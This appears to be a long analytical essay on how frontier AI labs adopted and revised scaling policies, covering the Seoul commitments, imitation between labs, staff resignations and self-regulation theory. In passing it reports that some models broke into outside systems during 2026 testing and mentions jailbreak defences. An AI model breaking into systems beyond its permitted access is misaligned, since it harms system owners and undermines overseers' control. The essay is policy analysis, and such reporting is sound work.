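These companies appear to have faced few consequences for missing the date. The commitments contain no penalty, and by early 2025 the British prime minister who had announced them was out of office. According to the forum post of May 2024, most of the signatories employed nobody who worked on evaluating dangerous abilities, and people might not notice if a company produced a basically meaningless policy. A small company with no such staff could hire some, publish a thin policy or publish nothing, and publishing nothing took the least effort.

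IBM summarised the AI governance it already had, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Both companies could say they had responded, but neither document deals with the severe risks that the commitments were about.

Four more companies joined after Seoul, and the UK government added them to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Two of the four, the Chinese firms 01.AI and MiniMax, published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise. Chinese firms had meanwhile made a separate set of domestic commitments in similar language, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so they did not object to such promises in general. They may have cared more about a promise their own government would notice.

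Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, published its policy in July 2024, seven months before its name appeared on the list of signatories. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a policy: the three leading labs and Magic. The Seoul announcement two months before Magic's policy may have encouraged it, but Magic shows that a small company could decide to write a scaling policy without having signed anything or facing a deadline. It is also the only company on METR's list known to have done so after Seoul, while thirteen signatories had not yet published theirs and most of them were waiting for February.

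## Did the labs copy one another?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been following Anthropic when they adopted the second and third scaling policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the only one when OpenAI announced that it would write its own. The Seoul deadline cannot explain the two later policies, because both labs published them before the Seoul signatories had promised anything.

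Anthropic said in October 2024 that it had aimed to offer an example that might inspire other companies. In February 2026 it described this as a "race to the top", in which AI companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards. It judged that this had worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

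A company that says its rivals copied it is claiming to lead the industry, so the claim needs independent evidence. Rivals might follow for two reasons. A lab may borrow a competitor's text because that takes less work than writing its own, in which case the two policies should have similar wording. Or a lab may fear looking careless beside a competitor that has a policy. That fear could make it publish sooner, and if competition raises standards, the later policies should be at least as strict as the first.

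### How OpenAI came to write its framework

OpenAI announced its plan on 26 October 2023, 37 days after Anthropic published. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced a Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team was to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" and already had a list of dangers to study: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt. In an update for the British summit, dated the same day, OpenAI (2023) presented the planned framework as part of its progress on the White House commitments.

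By 9 December the team was finishing the document, now called the Preparedness Framework. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Madry (2023) said the whole company had helped shape it. He listed learning from others among his team's principles but did not mention Anthropic or METR.

OpenAI had 90 days between Anthropic's publication and its own, about as long as Amodei had spent on the RSP. That was enough time to write a framework from scratch, and more than enough with Anthropic's policy to work from. But OpenAI had probably started planning before Anthropic published, because it announced a new team only 37 days afterward, and choosing a team's leader, mission and four subjects usually takes longer than that.

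It is unclear from the dates whether OpenAI copied Anthropic. In September 2023, Anthropic published its safety policy, the British government asked leading companies to describe theirs, and METR publicly explained the idea. Any of these could have led to OpenAI's announcement in late October.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", with a link on those words to METR's post, and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Anthropic was the only company that had published such a policy, so OpenAI was crediting its rival without naming it. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own account because few companies like to advertise a competitor. It shows that OpenAI knew of Anthropic's policy and saw its own framework as the same kind of document, but not that OpenAI would have written nothing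 otherwise.

### How Google DeepMind came to write its framework

Google DeepMind credited more sources. A footnote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* links to the British government's paper on safety processes, METR's post, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, in that order. The company used the British government's term for the general approach, "Responsible Capability Scaling". This was tactful, since the framework came out four days before a summit that Britain was co-hosting, and it also avoided Anthropic's name for the idea.

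The company's researchers had helped write *Model evaluation for extreme risks* four months before Anthropic's policy. By the time the company published its framework, its Frontier Safety Team had built a set of tests for extreme risks and tried them on the company's best models. Dragan and colleagues said that this team had coordinated work on the framework across the company and that the framework built on the company's own research. The company's interest in testing is therefore very unlikely to have come from Anthropic, although Anthropic may have provided an example of how to turn test results into company policy.

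Five months later, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, safety staff Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described the framework as similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They were pleased that their small team had led Google's strategy and had shown that the approach could work at a large technology company as well as at "small startups". They were therefore knowingly adapting an idea that others had used first. They also agreed with outside critics that the framework contained no commitments, and said the science was too young to support any. Just after the release, one of those critics had hoped, in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company was only rushing to publish something before Seoul.

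### The three texts side by side

The table compares the first version of each policy.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Catastrophic misuse; self-replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattacks; speeding up AI research |
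| When to test again | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | After a twofold rise in effective compute or a major breakthrough in method | After a sixfold rise in effective compute, and after every three months of fine-tuning |
| Security | Criminals unlikely to steal the weights; costly even for a state | Hardened by the time a model reaches High | Five levels, not yet matched to thresholds |
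| Condition for release | Expert red-teamers fail to get catastrophic help | Medium risk or lower once safeguards are in place | Safeguards suited to the ability and its use |
| If safeguards are late | Pause training or delay release | No release at High; no further development at Critical | Put release or development on hold, or add other measures, such as more precise tests |
| Outside checks | No promise of an outside audit | Independent audits of test results | A promise to explore them |

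Suppose a new model can guide a biology undergraduate through making a known weapon, and the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic would have to pause training until it had secured the weights. OpenAI would rate the model High, so it could not release the model and would have to improve security, but it could continue development. It would have to stop only if the model reached Critical, for instance by helping anyone to make such a weapon, and the safeguards could not bring the risk back down. OpenAI described pausing as a "last resort", though potentially a necessary one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) let the company put the model on hold or choose another measure to keep it from crossing the threshold unprotected.

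Each lab thus kept the basic idea that certain test results should trigger certain safeguards, but wrote a weaker rule about stopping than the lab before it. This is hard to reconcile with a race to the top, because a company under pressure to match Anthropic would have matched the clause that Anthropic considered most notable. The pressure may have been enough to make a lab publish a policy but not to accept its most demanding part. OpenAI did go further than Anthropic in promising independent audits, although its own advisory group and leadership would decide how often they took place.

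### Copying or a common source?

Some of OpenAI's wording closely resembles Anthropic's. Both companies defined a catastrophe partly as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and both measured a model's help with weapons against what someone could learn from textbooks and search engines. The search engine comparison is obvious, but the dollar figure is less so, and OpenAI probably got it either from Anthropic's policy or from someone who advised both companies.

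Each lab also seems to have done its own thinking. All three set their test intervals in multiples of effective compute, which suggests a common source, but each chose a different multiple, even though copying a rival's number would have been easier. Only OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion, a danger that Madry's team had listed from the start.

METR is the most likely common source for the overall design, since it had been encouraging several labs to adopt that design. Self-replication, METR's speciality, appears in all three policies. RAND is another common source. Google DeepMind tied its security levels to a RAND scale for how well a company protects its models from theft, and Anthropic had worked with the researchers developing RAND's recommendations. Painter later said that RAND's report had greatly influenced many companies' policies. Two policies that follow RAND will be similar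 even if neither company has read the other's.

The labs also had regular ways to exchange ideas, including the Frontier Model Forum, which was older than any of their scaling policies. Its influence on the first policies is hard to see, and Google DeepMind did not list it among its sources in 2024. By September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had added the forum's technical reports to its footnote, alongside METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. By then the forum had evidently become one of the places where the labs agreed on common methods. Staff also cooperated directly, and according to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind researchers contributed to a set of dangerous-capability tests that OpenAI published.

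OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published scaling policies even if Anthropic had not. Both had staff working on dangerous capabilities, METR was offering them a design, and the British government was asking to see a policy. But managers find it easier to turn down a proposal that no competitor has accepted. Anthropic's example probably brought OpenAI's policy forward by some months and supplied part of its wording. Anthropic's effect on Google DeepMind is harder to separate from the effects of OpenAI and the approaching summit.

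The example had much less effect on Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, three of the richest companies in the industry. They waited 17 months, until the Seoul deadline, so if there was a race to the top, they took no part in it during that time.

### Clearer copying among the latecomers

The labs that wrote policies later left clearer signs of borrowing. METR's *Common Elements* quotes all twelve policies side by side. Microsoft graded its models low, medium, high or critical, the same four grades OpenAI had used in 2023, with closely matching definitions.

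| Grade for weapons of mass destruction | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Helps existing experts to create a known threat | Helps an existing expert to develop a known threat |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or someone with basic training to create a known one | Helps an expert to develop a new threat, or someone of medium skill to develop a known one |
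| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone to create a known one | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for someone of low skill |

Microsoft and OpenAI would be very unlikely to produce the same scale with the same levels if they had worked separately. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold OpenAI's models, so it had good reason to use the same scale. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" also resembles Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", but similar names are much weaker evidence of copying than shared definitions.

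METR helped latecomers copy the leading labs. Its first comparison of safety policies, published in August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a company starting work on its own policy that autumn had a guide to what the leaders had in common. Such a guide was mostly what firms with strong security teams had wanted from Painter. By February 2025 he was describing the result as a "pseudo-standard" for comparing very different firms.

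Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They are right about the general design, but Microsoft took its weapons scale from OpenAI. Imitation explains a good deal of what the 2025 policies contained, but the companies wrote them that winter because of the Seoul deadline.

However, the labs did not simply converge. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks, which brought its list closer to the three that METR found most common: biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Five months later, Google DeepMind added large-scale manipulation to its own framework. It would not have added a danger that a leading rival had just dropped if it were following the other labs.

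### Clauses that depend on rivals

If a lab can follow a rival in tightening its rules, it can also follow one in loosening them, and the scaling policies explicitly allow this. When Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, it added that if it ever lowered its safeguards under that clause, it would invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government.

OpenAI added its own version six months later. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such change. Its clause applies only after a rival releases such a model, whereas Anthropic could act if it expected that a rival was about to cross a threshold.

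OpenAI added its clause after Anthropic did, which is consistent with copying, but OpenAI could have arrived at it independently. METR had recommended such a clause to companies from the beginning, and DeepSeek's success that winter had given companies a new reason to want one.

Google DeepMind has reasoned similarly but has not gone as far. It acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. This is a fair point about theft, because if five companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief will target the one with the weakest security.

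When one lab invokes a clause of this kind, it can lead others to invoke theirs. For example, three labs might each promise to keep a burdensome safeguard unless a rival goes without it. If a fourth company, which has promised nothing, releases an equally capable model without the safeguard, the first lab may relax its own, which gives the second and third another reason to do the same. All three have in effect tied their standards to the least careful company near the frontier. Without the clauses, though, the three careful labs might fall behind the fourth, which was the danger METR had in mind when it proposed them.

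### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Anthropic's third RSP, published on 24 February 2026, made rivals' conduct central to its policy. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with more modest safeguards and will adopt the stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

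Anthropic gave three connected reasons:

- Its tests could no longer show whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not count on governments to hold everyone to the same rules.
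- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

In a TIME interview quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

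Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, instead presented the revision mainly as a repair of design flaws, and said he had been pushing for it since February 2025. In his view, the old policy set targets that would make the risk low, regardless of whether the company could reach them. A clear and achievable target had worked well, leading Anthropic to build much stronger protection against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons. But the next targets included keeping out state-backed hackers, possibly within two years, which he thought would require a pause of years or something close to it. He felt great pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed the line, because finding that it had could do the company so much damage.

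The two explanations overlap. Karnofsky did not think a long pause would be wise for Anthropic alone, but he allowed that it might be wise if the rest of the industry could be relied on to pause too. The main flaw he identified was that Anthropic had to pause if it missed a target it could not reach, and this was a flaw largely because rivals would not pause too. Unclear test results would have been a problem in any case. If the same rule had bound every leading lab, Anthropic would probably still have rewritten its thresholds, but it would have had much less reason to drop the pause.

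Anthropic did not point to anything a particular rival had done. It responded to what it expected competitors to do, and outsiders cannot easily check that expectation. A company that found its promise too burdensome could give the same explanation. Karnofsky's account is some evidence against that reading, because he took responsibility for the change and admitted that Anthropic had given people too strong an impression that its promise was binding.

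This impression was the critics' main complaint. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. He still thought it more honest to break the commitments openly now than silently later. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction was rather negative, came to a similar view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they thought that leaving the promise in place while planning to use the escape clause would have encouraged the company to play down its risks. But they also thought that if no company can act alone, as Anthropic argued, it should campaign harder for rules that bind them all.

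On 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. It used that freedom that November, when it delayed training although no clause required it to.

### Have rivals followed the new policy?

Anthropic's 2026 revision offers a new test of whether labs copy one another, because it weakened some commitments and added others. A rival could copy the weakening by dropping its own promise to stop. It could also copy the additions by publishing regular risk reports, which assess the overall danger from a company's models, or a safety roadmap, a public list of goals against which the company grades itself.

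Williams and Freund feared that other labs would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind's next revision, 52 days later, does not fit that fear well. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the company began to track some risks earlier and raised its security standard for misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. In July, however, the review panel found that all four leading American labs had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which supports the fear better. But OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's revision, so OpenAI, at least, had not waited for Anthropic to go first.

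The risk reports are a poor test of upward imitation because the law now calls for something similar. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents broadly match what companies are expected to supply under California's Senate Bill 53 and the European code of practice. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its duties under Californian and European law. If OpenAI publishes an assessment that looks like one of Anthropic's, the reason may be legislation rather than imitation.

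The roadmap is a better test of copying, because Anthropic designed it to give much more detail than any existing law requires. Its goals include "moonshot" security research and central records of all critical development work, and Anthropic had met two of the goals by April. A rival that published a similar list and graded itself in public would very probably have got the idea from Anthropic. Nine months on, there is little sign that any rival has done this. In 2023 OpenAI announced plans for its own policy within six weeks of Anthropic's, but the British government was also asking for one then, and METR was offering to help write it.

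Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and they would cost about the same. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will make the same promise. Good safeguards would then spread quickly once somebody had built them. But if companies only promise to match one another, they may all wait, so somebody still needs another reason to improve their safeguards first.

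## Did employees push the labs into it?

Employees can push a lab towards a safety commitment by protesting in public, by resigning, or by writing the commitment themselves and persuading managers to accept it. Work inside a company is much harder to see than protests and resignations, which are easy to date, but it probably did more to produce the scaling policies.

### Google's weapons pledge

The clearest case of staff pressure predates all the commitments. In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The following spring about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and to publish a policy against ever building "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Six days later its chief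 executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons.

Google very probably made this promise, and made it when it did, because of the protest. The company had worked with the Pentagon for months without such a policy, then published one about two months after the letter became public. Employees had less control over what the policy said. They wanted Google out of the business of war, but Pichai said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The contract they opposed was also easy to give up, because it was due to expire in 2019 and Google could let it lapse.

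Google kept the weapons pledge until 4 February 2025, when it deleted the list of uses it had ruled out. Google DeepMind issued the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework the same day, so the company dropped one set of voluntary limits while extending another. By then protest had become riskier for staff, because Google had fired dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

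Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon deal. She left after OpenAI had revealed its plans, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). A single resignation at that stage gave OpenAI much less reason to reconsider than Google had in 2018.

### The departures of May 2024

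No petition like the Maven letter preceded the scaling policies, and OpenAI's best-known departures came too late to have caused its policy. OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike left in mid-May 2024. They had led the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people. On 17 May Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Google DeepMind published its framework that same day, and the Seoul announcement came four days later, so both must have been largely settled by then.

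The "Right to Warn" letter appeared on 4 June. Its 13 signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and only four of the eleven from OpenAI still worked there. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that prevent people from criticising a company over risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- allow open criticism;
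- refrain from punishing employees who go public after other channels have failed.

The letter was about whether employees could tell anyone if a company ignored its own promises. It contained no request for capability thresholds or a commitment to pause.

Earlier arguments inside OpenAI may still have affected its framework. Leike said he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders before he left, according to Fortune (2025). He and Sutskever had also obtained a pledge of 20% of OpenAI's computing power for the Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023. Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, describes this as a nontrivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing. Leike later said that his team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders left. Leike had lost an internal dispute and may have exaggerated, but the episode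 suggests that senior researchers could more easily get OpenAI to announce a costly promise than to keep it.

The departures did change how OpenAI treated its staff. On 17 May the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, had refused to sign. Altman apologised the next day, and within a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from these agreements. On 28 May it created a board safety and security committee that included Altman. In September it reorganised the committee without him, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave it the power to delay a release.

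The Right to Warn letter did not cause OpenAI to release its former employees or to create the committee, because both came first. Given the timing, Vox's report and Kokotajlo's refusal likely led OpenAI to change the exit agreements. The departures probably contributed to the committee's creation, but OpenAI announced the committee along with the news that it had begun training its next major model, and a company might want to show new oversight at that point even if no one had left.

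The letter is a more plausible cause of later changes. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy for employees who want to raise concerns. By then former staff had also complained to the US financial regulator about the exit agreements, and senators had written to the company, so the letter was only one source of pressure. California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report dangers.

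The controversy also seems to have influenced the scaling policy of a rival, Anthropic. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns, and to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic had been criticized that summer for having used some such clauses itself. The revision is the clearest example of open dissent changing the text of a scaling policy.

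### Who wrote the policies?

An earlier group of departures mattered much more. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes Anthropic as a rival started by safety staff who had left OpenAI. Dario Amodei was among them. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes of METR had also worked at OpenAI. The first scaling policy was therefore largely the work of people who had left OpenAI and could set their own priorities elsewhere.

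Amodei first tried to constrain OpenAI while he worked there. According to Tech Brew, his notes show that he argued for a "merge and assist" clause in the company's charter. If another developer came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely, the clause would have required OpenAI to stop competing with it and give it OpenAI's resources. The clause was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but as the deal closed he found out that Microsoft could veto any such merger. Amodei now runs a competitor and benefits from this account, but a participant's notes are better evidence than a recollection given in an interview.

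At Anthropic he had no superior to persuade, and he wrote drafts of the RSP himself. The people who most wanted this first policy were running the company, so it makes little sense to say that employees pushed Anthropic into it.

OpenAI's leaders gave the job to Aleksander Madry's new Preparedness team. They evidently wanted such work done, and there is no public sign that they resisted the framework when the team produced it. Madry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, was closely involved in the April 2025 version and then stepped down, according to Obsolete. That version dropped Madry's threshold for persuasion. Given Candela's involvement, safety staff may have agreed with the change or even proposed it, so Madry's departure doesn't necessarily explain it.

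OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August 2026. OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework to classify models in September. One reason for safety staff to want a written policy is that their colleagues may still have to apply it after they leave.

The best evidence that ordinary employees brought about a scaling policy comes from Google DeepMind. Its safety researchers said that their small team had led Google's strategy on scaling policy. Allan Dafoe, one of the three people who announced the framework, had founded a research centre on AI governance before he joined the company. Safety staff have an interest in describing themselves as influential, but these researchers were also frank about the framework's weakness. Google had until February 2025 to meet the Seoul deadline,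 so without this team it would probably have published later. The public record does not show whether managers removed firmer promises from a draft.

Much less is known about who drafted the policies at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All three companies published theirs in the month of the Seoul deadline, and they could have assigned the work to meet it without any pressure from employees.

Once a policy exists, it can give the staff responsible for it more influence. Holden Karnofsky gave the example of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden help from a model. Good defences needed work from many departments with other priorities. They also annoyed customers when they blocked harmless requests, and some customers asked for exemptions. The RSP gave the staff responsible for it a stated company goal to cite when they argued for the defences. Karnofsky believes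 Anthropic would not have achieved the same level of protection without something very like the RSP.

Yet he also led the revision that dropped the commitment to pause. This is the best-documented case of a safety-minded employee changing a scaling policy, and the change loosened it. Employees who worry about catastrophe do not all want labs to make the same commitments.

### Scarce researchers as leverage

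Employees have more power over a company that cannot easily replace them. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Investors also pressured OpenAI, and it reinstated him five days after the dismissal.

They did not use this power to demand stricter safeguards. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the company's commercial prospects made employees' shares potentially worth millions of dollars. A researcher paid in shares loses money if caution makes the company less valuable. The need to keep staff can therefore push managers towards faster growth just as easily as towards a safety policy. It probably pushed them more towards growth in the week of Altman's dismissal, which fell after OpenAI announced its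 planned framework but before it published the text.

A lab may still publish a policy partly to attract the minority who care most about safety. Labs need these people to run dangerous-capability tests and build safeguards, and can lose them to other labs. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, followed in August 2024. These moves fit the idea that a reputation for caution helps with hiring. But Schulman left again in February 2025 for Thinking Machines, a start-up that METR did not include in its count of companies with scaling policies that December. People also change jobs for money, friends and interesting work, so these moves are weak evidence of how much a published policy matters.

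There is little direct evidence that any lab wrote its policy to recruit staff. Recruitment is also a more plausible motive for Anthropic than for Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic's founders had left a lab over safety concerns and needed to hire people who shared them, while Amazon and Microsoft could employ thousands of engineers who were unfamiliar with capability thresholds.

The effect of a resignation also depends on the person's job. Losing a safety researcher may leave a lab with fewer people to object to the next launch, while losing someone who makes models more capable may slow development, at least until the lab finds a replacement. Most of the prominent resignations before the autumn of 2026 came from people in safety or governance, whose departures did less to delay products.

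### The autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon was an exception. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, an admission that is more believable because it weakened his own case.

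His warning had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days. Sharma's protest did not stop Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause later that month.

If publicity makes a resignation more influential, Coxon's should have had the largest effect. The timing is consistent with an effect, but the companies had already begun to change course before Coxon resigned.

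| Date in 2026 | Employees and their supporters | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| June | – | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause frontier development |
| 7 August | – | OpenAI pauses parts of the development of its Astra model |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | – |
| By 15 September | Serving Anthropic staff publicly support some of his claims | Chief executives call for a slowdown |
| 20 September | – | OpenAI begins a pause in training and evaluation |
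| 29 September | – | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 3 October | David Robinson explains why he left OpenAI | OpenAI says it is tightening security |
| 8 October | Yoshua Bengio urges staff to leave the labs | – |
| 30 November | – | Anthropic announces a training delay; OpenAI proposes common limits |

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Anthropic's request for an option to slow down, which came about three months before Coxon resigned. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, which came a month before he resigned. PBS reported that both companies had also suspended some evaluations that summer after their models broke into outside systems. Coxon cited such incidents among his reasons for alarm. The incidents could easily have caused both the resignations and the new precautions, in which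 case the two would have occurred together even if managers had ignored their staff.

Coxon may well have affected when the chief executives spoke. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the executives' calls for a slowdown added to a surge of public attention that had begun with his post. Employees who stayed helped keep the story in the news. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that people there earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, according to Fortune (2026). After that, executives could hardly dismiss Coxon as an eccentric. But calling for the whole industry to slow down does not commit a chief executive to doing anything alone.

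The promises that followed are harder to attribute to Coxon. The White House accord came three weeks after his post and Anthropic's training delay twelve weeks after, with incidents, government pressure and further warnings in between. His influence would be much clearer if an internal message showed executives discussing how many researchers might follow him, but no such message is public.

Before he resigned, Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI had promised the White House reports of this kind in 2023, so he was one of the employees who kept that commitment going. He argued that the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule. OpenAI released products and strengthened its safeguards when something went wrong, and he thought this guaranteed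 periodic failures that would grow as the models did.

Robinson's essay appeared two days after OpenAI's September pause ended and four days after the accord, so it caused neither. OpenAI replied that it was already tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Robinson wanted something slower and more thorough, with the layers of backup found in nuclear power plants.

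### Should the cautious ones stay?

Five days after Robinson's essay, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that their work was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also told readers that LawZero, a non-profit he had founded that is trying to build safer AI, needed people like them.

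Former staff partly support his pessimism. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race and tried to do their part as safely as they could. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that many safety researchers feel trapped. If their company stops, they expect less conscientious people to take its place, and if it continues, they risk taking part in enormous harm. Employees who believe this have little reason to threaten a strike over a pause clause, because they doubt that a pause by one company would help.

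Such accounts are a poor basis for judging insiders' influence because those who succeed seldom write them. An employee who persuades a manager to add a threshold to a draft usually stays and cannot discuss the draft in public, while one who loses the argument may resign and explain why in a magazine. The public record therefore overrepresents failures. Staff also have reasons to be discreet. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though nobody had reported a link to Robinson's departure.

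This objection justifies giving insiders more credit than they get in the headlines, but not unlimited credit, because quiet influence should leave some traces. At Google DeepMind, those traces are the researchers' own account and the names on the framework. If safety staff had the same influence at Meta or Microsoft, we might expect a former employee to describe it eventually. Dated drafts would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed that managers first rejected a clause and then accepted it.

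Bengio's advice could also change who remains in the labs to argue for safety. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that when an organisation declines, the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the most likely to complain. A lab that lost its safety staff but kept its pretraining researchers could continue to build models at much the same speed, with fewer people to insist on its thresholds. Benton, who left Anthropic to join METR, hopes to be more useful from outside. He intends to work on independent checks of the companies, including Anthropic.

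## Were the promises meant to head off laws?

A legislature can compel a company's managers to act, while employees can persuade or embarrass them. A company that sees a strict law coming may therefore promise something milder first, hoping that legislators will leave it alone. Long before the AI labs promised anything, economists had worked out when this strategy should benefit a company.

### How a modest promise can stop a strict law

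*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out a theory of how companies can head off pollution laws by cutting some pollution voluntarily. The public has to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a law. If companies have already cleaned up a little, a law would achieve less, and the campaign may no longer be worth the effort.

In a simple version, the public campaigns for a law only if B − v > K, where B is the law's value to the public, v is the value of what companies already do voluntarily, and K is the cost of the campaign. Suppose the law would be worth 100 and the campaign would cost 60. Without a promise, the public gains 40 by campaigning, so it goes ahead. If the companies adopt safeguards worth 41, the law would add only 59, so nobody campaigns. If those safeguards cost the companies 20 and the law would have cost them 70, they save 50.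 The public also does slightly better, because it gets 41 instead of 40.

If the campaign cost 110, nobody would start one, so the companies would not need to promise anything. If it cost 10, the companies would have to offer safeguards worth at least 90, which might be nearly as expensive as the law. So we should expect companies to make such promises when a law is a real danger but not close to certain.

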